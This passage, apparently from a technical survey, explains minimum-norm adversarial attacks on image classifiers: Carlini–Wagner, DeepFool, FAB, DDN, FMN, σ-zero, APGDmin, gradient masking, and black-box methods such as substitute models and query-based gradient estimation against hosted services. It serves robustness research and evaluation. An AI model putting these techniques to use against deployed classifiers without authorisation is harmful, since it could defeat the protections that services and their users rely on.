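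Carlini and Wagner tested the logit margin on MNIST with different values of c. Below c = 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above c = 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. They attribute the longer perturbations to greedy early steps that reduce the penalty without limiting the perturbation's size.

### Which penalty works best

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties. The table shows four of them on MNIST, with random target classes and the tanh substitution. The mean lengths cover successful attacks only.

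| Penalty | Attacks that succeeded | Mean ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 100% | 3.47 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Margin between probabilities instead of logits | 44% | 3.22 |
| Amount by which the target's probability falls short of 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |

In Carlini and Wagner's tests, cross-entropy, the usual choice before their work, always succeeded, with perturbations 25% longer than those from the logit margin. The two penalties based directly on probabilities failed about half the time, so these figures don't support their claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven penalties.

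The shape of softmax explains those failures. On a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then steep. A c large enough to get the search moving on the flat part is far too large once it reaches the steep part. For the penalty based on a probability of 0.5, the average c was about a million.

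Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, but it is less convincing there because cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the probability, which has a substantial slope even when the probability is tiny. The overshoot in the one-value example is a more plausible reason for cross-entropy's longer perturbations.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to the misclassification, restores the least useful pixel to its original value and freezes it there. It stops when the ℓ2 attack fails with the remaining pixels. The resulting set of pixels is small, though a smaller one may exist.

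The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the norm penalises only the first. The next step may reduce the first and increase the second, and the search can alternate between them indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the attack succeeds with all changes below it.

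### Distances compared with earlier attacks

For each image, Carlini and Wagner targeted every wrong class, or 100 random ones on ImageNet, and kept the adversarial example closest to the original. The table compares the average distances with those of the best earlier attack they tested under each norm. For ℓ0 this was JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels two at a time. For ℓ2 it was DeepFool, and for ℓ∞ it was iterative gradient sign, a version of FGSM that takes many small steps.

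| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Carlini–Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| ℓ0 | JSMA | 17 | 20 | failed |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| ℓ∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |

The largest gains were under ℓ0 and ℓ2. DeepFool's perturbations were five times as long as Carlini and Wagner's on CIFAR-10, so relying on DeepFool would have made that network seem far more robust than it was. Under ℓ∞ there was little difference, and on CIFAR-10 the earlier attack found smaller changes, contrary to Carlini and Wagner's claim to have found closer examples in every case.

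Smaller perturbations also looked different. When JSMA's inventors started from an all-black image and altered it until a network classified it as a digit, the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were recognisable. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, none of the digits was recognisable.

### The test of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks to test defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant called the temperature, often 100, before softmax. The defender then uses the network's output probabilities as labels to train a second, identical network at the same temperature, and runs this second network at a temperature of 1. Papernot and colleagues, who proposed the method, had reported that it cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%.

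Training at a temperature of 100 makes the network produce logits about 100 times larger. When the division by temperature is removed, softmax saturates. If the logits for "cat", "fox" and "lorry" grew from 4.0, 3.2 and 0.5 to 400, 320 and 50, the probability of "fox" would fall from 0.30 to about 10⁻³⁵, and that of "lorry" would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradients of these probabilities are then zero or close to zero, so attacks that depend on them stop making progress. But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which class scores highest, so by itself it doesn't change the decision boundary or the minimal perturbation.

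The Carlini–Wagner attacks use the logits directly and succeeded on every image under all three norms. L-BFGS also worked again once it used a penalty based on logits. FGSM still failed after the researchers corrected for the temperature, and they could not explain why.

Distillation lengthened the perturbations somewhat. With random targets, the mean ℓ2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say distillation added almost no value, which understates the CIFAR-10 result, although a perturbation of 0.60 is still very small. On MNIST, they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation between temperature and distance (−0.05). Raising the temperature made the older attacks fail more often but did not move adversarial examples farther from the original inputs.

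Carlini and Wagner also defeated distillation without attacking the distilled network directly, by making adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and testing them on a distilled one. Minimal perturbations transfer poorly between networks, so they raised the confidence parameter κ to make the first network misclassify more confidently. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary networks at κ = 20. Achieving this on the distilled network required κ = 40.

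### Cost and current standing

The attack is slow because it repeats a long optimisation for many values of c. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced an attack with no such constant to tune. On MNIST, it came within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner distance in 100 iterations, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took 54,007.

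Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network. They scored each attack by how closely its distances matched the shortest found by any attack in the benchmark, with 100% for a perfect match. The table shows the ℓ2 results on five CIFAR-10 networks for the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack, as implemented in five software libraries.

| Network | Worst Carlini–Wagner implementation | Best Carlini–Wagner implementation | Best attack of any kind |
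|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.3% | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Certified defence | 44.0% | 60.3% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 44.8% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 58.0% | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 68.8% | 95.5% | 98.4% |

On three of the networks, the best implementation came within three percentage points of the leading attack, but the choice of library could matter more than the choice of attack. Some implementations compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which uses up the budget faster. The budget also puts the method at a disadvantage, since most implementations run 10,000 steps for each value of c by default. Its fixed step size may also hurt its results, because none of the top-ranked attacks used one. The ℓ∞ version did much worse, averaging 62.5%, slightly below FGSM.

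By 2026, the attack was no longer an obvious choice for finding the smallest perturbation. Scionis and colleagues built their test suites from seven minimum-norm methods that did not include it, so their results don't show how it would have ranked. It is still a common reference attack. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses it alongside AutoAttack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as a stronger test than FGSM that takes more computation.

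The Carlini–Wagner attack can be a weak test if it runs for too few steps. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) ran it for 10 steps of size 0.01 and varied its strength through the number of binary search steps. Carlini and Wagner had run 10,000 iterations for each c and found that Adam usually needed about 1,000 to come within 5% of its final result. After only 10 steps, the attack may miss adversarial examples that a full run would find, which would make a network look more robust than it is.

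## Moving to the nearest boundary and shrinking the radius: DeepFool to σ-zero

The Carlini–Wagner attack spends most of its time searching for c, the constant that weighs misclassification against perturbation size. No single value suits every image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* reports that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ for some digits to 2⁵ for others, a factor of 65,536.

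Other attacks don't use the constant. DeepFool and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) estimate where the decision boundary lies and step towards it. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) and Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) search for a misclassification within some radius of the image, then change the radius depending on whether they found one. All four are white-box attacks, which means the attacker can compute the network's gradients. They take an image, its label and the network, and return an altered image.

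### DeepFool

DeepFool applies the distance formula for linear classifiers to a network, one step at a time.

1. For every other class, compute the current class's margin over it and the gradient of that margin.
2. Divide each margin by the length of its gradient. This would be the exact distance to that class if the network were linear.
3. Move straight to the estimated boundary of the class with the smallest distance.
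4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.

DeepFool adds up the steps and multiplies the sum by 1.02 to carry the image across the boundary. For other norms, the dual norm of the gradient replaces its length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that with two classes, the algorithm is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function with many inputs.

A small example shows why the result need not be minimal. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, u and v, which both start at 0 and can take any value. The margin between the current class and the only other class is 1 − u(1 + v). At the starting point, raising u reduces the margin and changing v has no effect, so DeepFool raises u to 1, where the margin is zero, and stops. With the 2% enlargement, the perturbation has length 1.02. But once u is above 0, raising v also reduces the margin. The nearest boundary point is about (0.72,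 0.38), which is 0.82 from the start.

Each step takes the shortest route from the current point to the estimated boundary, without accounting for the distance from the original image. DeepFool also stops at the first misclassification it finds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their greedy method is not guaranteed to reach the minimum, but they believed its results were good approximations.

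The DeepFool paper compares DeepFool with FGSM and L-BFGS. The table gives the average ratio of the perturbation's length to the image's length, and the time per image. The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a laptop.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
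| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter than those of L-BFGS, and it ran more than 30 times as fast because it usually needed fewer than three steps. The gap with FGSM is larger, but the comparison favours DeepFool. FGSM used a single ε for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, so most images received a larger change than they needed. FGSM is also designed for ℓ∞, whereas the table reports Euclidean length. Under ℓ∞, FGSM's changes were two to three times as large as DeepFool's on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, compared with three to five times in the table.

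Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that a poor estimate of the minimum can lead to a wrong conclusion about a defence. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM estimates overstated the benefit of the training and did not show a loss of robustness in the first round that was visible in the DeepFool estimates.

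DeepFool has the same weakness. *Decoupling Direction and Norm* later tested it on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks. Against DeepFool alone, the network classified 93.1% of digits correctly under perturbations of length up to 1.5. When the smallest perturbation found by DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner or DDN was used for each digit, accuracy fell to 67.3%. On an ordinary MNIST network, DeepFool found no adversarial example within 100 iterations for a quarter of the digits.

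DeepFool did better on larger images. On ImageNet, its median perturbation was the shortest of the three attacks, at 0.27, compared with 0.32 for DDN and 0.40 for Carlini–Wagner, though it failed on 1.5% of the photographs. On CIFAR-10, its mean perturbation was only 16% longer than Carlini–Wagner's. Carlini and Wagner had reported a fivefold gap on a network with the same architecture, so some of that gap may have come from the implementation of DeepFool or the particular trained network.

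### FAB: pulling back towards the original image

FAB uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool but changes the steps that follow. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes four main changes.

The first concerns the valid pixel range. DeepFool steps to the estimated boundary and then clips any pixel that has left the range, which can pull the image back from the boundary. In the earlier linear example, the input is (0.5, 0.8), the maximum value is 1, the margin over class B is 2 and the weight difference is (3, 4). Clipping shortens DeepFool's step from (0.24, 0.32) to (0.24, 0.2), which reduces the margin by only 1.52. FAB instead computes the nearest point that is both on the estimated boundary and within the range. Its step here is (0.4, 0.2), which reduces the margin to zero. The calculation takes about as long as sorting the pixels.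 If no valid image lies on the estimated boundary, FAB moves to the valid image closest to it.

FAB also corrects DeepFool's neglect of the original image. At each iteration, it finds the nearest point on the estimated boundary to the current image and the nearest point to the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two. The weight on the original image's point is

α = min( d / (d + d₀), αₘₐₓ )

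where d is the current image's distance to the estimated boundary and d₀ is the original image's distance to it. The linear approximation is most accurate near the current image, so α is small when that image is already close to the boundary. The cap αₘₐₓ was 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. FAB also steps slightly too far, by 5% on these datasets, to make crossing the boundary more likely.

After a misclassification, FAB records the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, shrinks it by 10% and continues from there. In the example with margin 1 − u(1 + v), the first step goes to (1.05, 0). Shrinking the perturbation gives (0.945, 0), where raising v now also reduces the margin. The next two misclassified points are at distances 0.955 and 0.902, closer than DeepFool's result and still approaching the minimum of 0.82. Finally, FAB searches the line between its best adversarial example and the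 original image for a closer boundary crossing.

FAB's last addition is to repeat the search from random points near the original image. Suppose the margin were 1 − u − v² instead. The gradient has no v component when v = 0, so a search from (0, 0) would stay on that line and return a perturbation of length 1. The shortest perturbation has length about 0.87, and a search from a random point with nonzero v can reach it.

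On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, each of these additions improved on DeepFool. But each iteration requires more computation, with two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, plus the gradients for all classes. FAB took 161 seconds for 1,000 MNIST digits with ten restarts and 1,613 seconds with 100. Computing all the gradients becomes slow with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a faster version targets one likely wrong class per run, though it still accepts any misclassification.

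### DDN: one radius, adjusted after every step

DDN avoids estimating the boundary's position. It keeps a radius ε, which starts at 1, and a perturbation of exactly that length. Each iteration has three parts:

- Take a step in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss. The step's length does not depend on the size of the gradient.
- Reduce ε by 5% if the current image is misclassified, and increase it by 5% if it is not.
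- Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixels to the valid range.

DDN therefore takes the perturbation's direction from the gradient and adjusts its length according to whether the current perturbation causes a misclassification. After the last iteration, it returns the shortest perturbation that caused one.

The 5% follows from the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, which alters one pixel by 1/255. Starting from a radius of 1, about a hundred successive 5% reductions reach that size. Once the direction has settled, the radius moves back and forth across the boundary. A 5% reduction followed by a 5% increase leaves it 0.25% smaller, so the search is finer than the individual steps.

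DDN needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration and is hundreds of times faster than the full Carlini–Wagner attack. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 iterations of DDN took just under ten minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours. DDN's perturbations were also shorter, with a mean length of 0.38 compared with 0.47. It failed on 0.4% of the photographs but succeeded on all of them with 300 iterations.

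DDN works only for ℓ2. It always rescales the perturbation to the full radius, which limits the attack's exploration under other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels.

### FMN: the same idea for four norms

FMN extends DDN to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It projects a perturbation only if its norm exceeds ε. It uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy and estimates the initial radius from the network. In the pseudocode below for an untargeted attack, ‖·‖_q is the dual norm, α is the step size and γ is the rate at which the radius changes.

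```
δ ← 0, ε ← 0, best ← none
repeat K times:
    m ← margin of the true class over its strongest rival at x + δ
    g ← gradient of m
    if m ≥ 0:                                  (still correct)
        if best is none:   ε ← ‖δ‖_p + m / ‖g‖_q
        otherwise:         ε ← ε × (1 + γ)
    otherwise:                                 (misclassified)
        if δ is the smallest success so far:   best ← δ
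        ε ← min( ε × (1 − γ), ‖best‖_p )
    δ ← δ − α × g / ‖g‖₂
    δ ← δ projected to size at most ε
    clip the pixels of x + δ to [0, 1]
    reduce α and γ
return x + best
```

FMN sets the radius with the linear formula until it finds a misclassification, so it reaches the boundary quickly. After that, it changes the radius by a small percentage. Both α and γ shrink over the run, so the perturbation crosses the boundary in smaller and smaller steps.

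The table shows FMN's steps on the example with margin 1 − u(1 + v), using the ℓ2 norm and no limits on the inputs. For simplicity, α stays at 0.5 and γ at 0.1.

| Iteration | Margin at the start | Smallest success | New radius ε | New perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | none | 1.000 | (0.50, 0.00) |
| 2 | 0.50 | none | 0.947 | (0.92, 0.22) |
| 3 | −0.12 | 0.947 | 0.852 | (0.79, 0.31) |
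| 4 | −0.04 | 0.852 | 0.767 | (0.70, 0.32) |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.844 | (0.76, 0.37) |
| 6 | −0.04 | 0.844 | 0.760 | (0.68, 0.35) |

In iteration 1, the margin is 1 and the gradient has length 1, so FMN estimates that the boundary is 1 away, but it moves only half that distance. At the new point, the gradient shows that raising v also helps, and the estimate falls to 0.947. The next perturbation succeeds, so FMN shrinks the radius twice. This overshoots into the correctly classified region at 0.767, so FMN enlarges the radius again. By iteration 6, its best perturbation is 0.844 long, about 3% above the minimum.

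On CIFAR-10, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* measured 25 to 30 milliseconds per query for FMN under ℓ2, compared with 84 to 109 for FAB. FMN usually came within 10% of its final result in fewer than 100 queries. It needed more on some MNIST networks trained to resist attacks, including 631 in one case.

FMN's developers describe it as robust to the choice of settings, but it is robust only compared with other attacks. They ran it on an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, first choosing the best settings for each image separately and then using the same settings for all images. The median number of changed pixels rose from 9 to 33, nearly four times as many. For the rival attack they tested, the median rose from 8 to 152.

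### Tuning FMN for each network

Because FMN depends on its settings, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) automated the choice of settings in *HO-FMN*. They rebuilt FMN so that an attacker can swap the loss, the step-size schedule and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). Each combination of the three is a separate version of the attack with its own settings to tune.

Trying every possible setting would take too long, so HO-FMN uses Bayesian optimisation. It first runs FMN with a few randomly chosen settings and records the median perturbation size for each. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the median for untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. HO-FMN next tries settings with a low predicted median or a very uncertain prediction, and updates the model after each run. The attacker then uses the best versions of FMN to evaluate the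 network.

Mura and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme images can distort a mean. They tested the method on 12 networks built to resist attacks and report that it found smaller perturbations than the attacks they compared it with. The method requires many extra runs of FMN on a set of validation images, and the attacker has to repeat them for every new network because the best settings can differ. Even when the median is low, the chosen settings may work badly on the images that are hardest to attack.

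### σ-zero: counting changed inputs smoothly

The ℓ0 count drops only when a change reaches exactly zero, so it has no gradient to guide a search. FMN works around this in its projection, which keeps only as many of the largest changes as ε allows and sets the rest to zero.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

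An unchanged input adds 0 to this sum. A change of 0.01 adds 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996, so each large change counts as almost 1. The slope is about a thousand times steeper at 0.01 than at 0.5, so minimising the sum pushes small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones. Penalising Euclidean length instead pushes hardest on the largest changes.

σ-zero minimises this sum, divided by the number of inputs, plus a loss for correct classification. While the image is still correctly classified, the loss is the logit margin plus 1. Once the image is misclassified, the loss is zero and only the approximate count remains. The attack therefore alternates between causing a misclassification and reducing the number of changes, without a constant like c to tune.

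Gradient descent tends to leave many changes tiny but nonzero, and each would still add one to the true count. After each step, σ-zero therefore resets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises when the image is misclassified and falls when it is not. It plays much the same role as the radius in FMN, which also tightens the restriction after a success and relaxes it after a failure. σ-zero returns the adversarial example it found with the fewest changed inputs.

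By default, σ-zero runs for 1,000 iterations, each with one forward and one backward pass. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for all 18 networks they tested and report that σ-zero was faster than the attacks they compared it with and found sparser perturbations. The search is approximate because finding the true ℓ0 minimum is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. On colour images, they counted each pixel's red, green and blue values separately, which gives 3,072 inputs for a CIFAR-10 image. Their counts are therefore not comparable with those from studies that count whole pixels.

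### APGDmin: a fixed-budget attack with a moving radius

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. It takes repeated gradient steps and, whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget ε, moves it back within that limit. Auto-PGD (APGD), one of the attacks in AutoAttack, adjusts its own step size during the run. To find a minimal perturbation with either attack, an attacker would have to rerun it with different values of ε.

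Scionis and colleagues turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack, APGDmin, by letting the radius change during a run. The initial radius comes from the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. As in FMN, the radius then shrinks towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation when the attack succeeds and grows when it fails, in steps that get smaller over the run.

An APGD step size suited to ε = 0.5 would be far too long at 0.05, so APGDmin scales the step size by the same factor as the radius. At certain checkpoints, it can also halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example found so far. The ℓ1 version keeps APGD's rule of changing only some of the inputs at each step. There is no ℓ0 version.

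In their tests, each run had 500 iterations, or 1,000 forward and backward passes. When Scionis and colleagues assembled suites of attacks with a total budget of 4,000 passes, their selection procedure allocated 3,200 to APGDmin under ℓ∞ and 2,900 under ℓ1. APGDmin therefore appears to be a useful addition to the older methods, although most of its passes went to different losses and random restarts, and a single run would be weaker.

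### The methods compared

All the methods in the table require the network's gradients and aim at any misclassification.

| Method | Norms | Output | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | First adversarial example found, enlarged by 2% | Gradients for all classes; often under 3 steps | Stops too far from the original image, or finds nothing |
| FAB | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Closest example over all iterations and restarts | 3 passes per iteration, plus gradients for all classes | Poor boundary estimates; slow with many classes |
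| DDN | ℓ2 | Closest example over all iterations | 2 passes per iteration; 100 to 1,000 iterations | Settles in a local minimum |
| FMN | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Closest example over all iterations | 2 passes per iteration; often under 100 iterations | Unsuitable settings; flat regions around the image |
| HO-FMN | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Tuned versions of FMN and their closest examples | Many FMN runs for each network | Settings that suit the typical image but not the hardest |
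| σ-zero | ℓ0 | Example with the fewest changed inputs | 2 passes per iteration; 1,000 iterations | Settles on a set of inputs that is larger than necessary |
| APGDmin | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Closest example over all iterations | 2 passes per iteration; 500 iterations | Depends on the loss and starting point |

### When gradients mislead

These attacks all rely on the gradient at the current image to indicate roughly where the boundary lies. On some networks it doesn't, so an attack can fail even though an adversarial example exists nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. It can be a side effect of how a network was trained, and several published defences worked only because of it.

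One cause is very large logits, which can reduce the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, as with defensive distillation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples* gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network whose developers had proposed a new training loss as a defence. The table shows the network's robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 90.2% |
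| Same attack, logits divided by a million | 12.9% |
| Same attack, logits divided by a million, larger steps | 2.5% |
| FAB | 0.3% |

The division changes no predictions, so the network was just as vulnerable before it. FAB didn't need this correction because it divides the margin by the length of the margin's gradient. Multiplying the logits by any constant changes both by the same factor, so the estimated distance stays the same. This also holds for DeepFool and for FMN's first radius. DDN is less well protected because it rescales the cross-entropy gradient to a standard length, which can't recover a direction once the gradient is exactly zero.

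Other networks have noisy or near-zero gradients around the image, and scaling the logits doesn't fix this. Suppose the margin is 1 and its gradient has length 0.001 at the original image. The linear formula puts the boundary 1,000 away, farther than any valid image, even if the margin drops sharply after a change of 0.5.

The FMN paper compares attacks on four MNIST networks, and the median ℓ2 perturbations show how much such regions can matter. Each attack used the same settings for all images. The last network was trained with interval bound propagation, a technique for proving robustness to small ℓ∞ changes.

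| Attack | No defence | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | Trained against ℓ2 attacks | Interval bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 1.54 | 1.59 | 2.81 | 16.30 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.63 | 5.15 | 3.71 | no result |
| DDN | 1.47 | 2.01 | 2.62 | 1.15 |
| FMN | 1.61 | 1.42 | 2.61 | 1.56 |

On the undefended network, the attacks differ by about 10%. On the last network, FAB's median is 14 times DDN's. The smallest perturbations found by any attack show that this network is the most fragile of the four to ℓ2 changes, but FAB's results alone would make it seem by far the most robust. The claim that FAB is robust to gradient masking therefore holds for badly scaled logits but not in general.

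Attackers can get past misleading gradients in several ways. FAB's random restarts move the search away from a flat region around the original image. FMN can avoid that region at the start by beginning at an image from another class and working back towards the original. Its developers also suggest reducing noise by averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image, but they left this for future work.

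Choosing the settings separately for each image also helped. On the interval bound propagation network, it cut FAB's median from 16.30 to 2.97 and DDN's from 1.15 to 0.79. The true median is therefore at most 0.79, so even the best result in the table for that network was at least 45% too high.

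## Finding small perturbations without the model's gradients

Many attackers can't compute the model's gradients. A company that offers image recognition over the internet usually keeps the network on its own servers and shows customers only the outputs. An attacker can then train a similar model and attack that instead, estimate gradients from the class scores if the service returns them, or use only the predicted labels.

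Each input sent to the model is called a query. Queries take time and often cost money, and a service may block users who send too many. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gives the example of Google's image service, which then accepted 1,800 requests a minute. Researchers therefore judge black-box attacks by both query count and perturbation size.

### Training a substitute

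Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. They uploaded MNIST training images, and MetaMind trained a network that returned only labels. The researchers then trained their own network, the substitute, on the target's answers:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images. They tried 150 MNIST test digits and 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad.
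2. Query the target for the label of each image.
3. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
4. From each image x, make a new image x + λ sign(∇F_c(x)), where F_c is the substitute's output for the class c that the target assigned to x. The step size λ was 0.1.
5. Add the new images to the set and repeat from step 2.

Step 4 is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the Jacobian, the matrix of every output's gradient. It moves each image in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output, because the target's labels there should be most informative about the target's boundaries. When the researchers made the new images by adding Gaussian noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. Switching λ between positive and negative every few rounds improved the substitute further.

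The set doubles in each round, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the attacker can switch to augmenting a fixed number of randomly chosen images per round. Augmenting 400 images per round after the third round would give a total of 2,000 after six.

The substitute based on trackpad digits reached 67.0% accuracy on MNIST and the one based on test digits 81.2%, compared with about 95% for the target. But when Papernot and colleagues used these substitutes to alter digits with FGSM at ε = 0.3, the target misclassified 78.7% and 84.2% of them. When the substitute was logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.2% and 88.9% of the altered examples. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also used the augmentation to train logistic-regression and deep substitutes.

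Only the substitute model needs gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out that the target can therefore be a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier.

A more accurate substitute does not necessarily produce examples that transfer better. On traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71%. Transfer also depended on the substitute's architecture. At ε = 0.4, 76% of examples transferred from a substitute with the target's architecture, but only 43% to 66% from eight others. Papernot and colleagues call this effect limited, but an attacker who doesn't know the architecture could lose nearly half the successes.

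### Why the minimum is often too small to transfer

In the earlier example with one input value, the input is 0.30 and the target's output changes at 0.42. If the substitute's output changes at 0.40, its minimal perturbation is 0.10, which isn't enough to fool the target. If the substitute's output changes at 0.45, its minimal perturbation of 0.15 fools both models but is longer than the target's minimum of 0.12. With many input values, the two boundaries can also face different directions. The shortest path to the substitute's boundary then meets the target's boundary at a slant, so a perturbation along that path has to be longer than the target's minimum to cross it.

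Attackers therefore usually push inputs well past the substitute's decision boundary. In one test by Papernot and colleagues, the share of examples that transferred rose from 22% at ε = 0.25 to 85% at ε = 0.5. Even the ε = 0.3 used against MetaMind allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8.4, about six times the average that Carlini and Wagner needed on their own MNIST network. Carlini and Wagner also had to raise their confidence parameter before their examples transferred reliably. Examples meant to produce a specific wrong class are even harder to transfer.

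Minimal examples are fragile even on the model they were made for. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) use this fragility as a defence in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*. They attack a suspected adversarial example again until its label changes, then take the new label as the original image's label. They expect this to be harder when the example lies farther from the decision boundary, as many black-box examples do.

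An attacker who can query the target can scale the perturbation found on the substitute model until it is just large enough to make the target misclassify the input, though a smaller perturbation may exist in another direction.

### Estimating gradients from class scores

An attacker who can see the class scores can measure how much a small input change affects them. Take the earlier linear classifier, which has a margin of 2 over class B and a weight difference of (3, 4). Raising the first value by 0.01 lowers the margin to 1.97, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it to 1.96. Dividing these drops by 0.01 gives the weight differences, 3 and 4, and the linear formula then gives the minimal perturbation. This method, called finite differences, also works if the service returns probabilities, because the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their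 logits.

On a deep network, the gradient estimate holds only near the current image, so the attacker must repeat it after each step. Each estimate takes one query for the unaltered image and one for each input value, or 785 queries for an MNIST digit and 150,529 for a typical ImageNet photograph. To use fewer queries, the attacker can measure how the score changes along a few random directions, multiply each direction by its measured slope and average the results. This estimate is noisier, but the attacker can choose the number of queries.

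These estimates can replace the gradients in a white-box attack. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, mention black-box versions of JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The black-box Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the original objective, so it still minimises the perturbation's size.

Random search needs no gradient estimates. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, tries changing a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the margin falls. Like PGD, it is a fixed-budget attack. LocalSearch, described by Morimoto and colleagues, tries changes to a few pixels at a time and keeps the one that most reduces the original class's probability. It stops when the label changes and doesn't shrink the perturbation afterwards.

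An attacker can also use fewer queries by searching fewer directions. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that the minimal ℓ2 perturbation of a linearised network is a combination of the gradients of its class scores. With 1,000 classes, it therefore lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, even if the image has 150,528 input values. The attacker doesn't know which dimensions these are, and they vary from image to image. The researchers estimate useful dimensions from the gradients of another model and restrict the attack's random directions to them. They report that this made both score-based and label-only attacks more efficient, but the method requires access to a second model and additional data.

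Defenders can disrupt score-based attacks by adding randomness to the network or by making its scores nearly constant around each image. Brendel and colleagues argue that these defences have less effect on attacks that use only labels.

### Why direction matters when only labels are available

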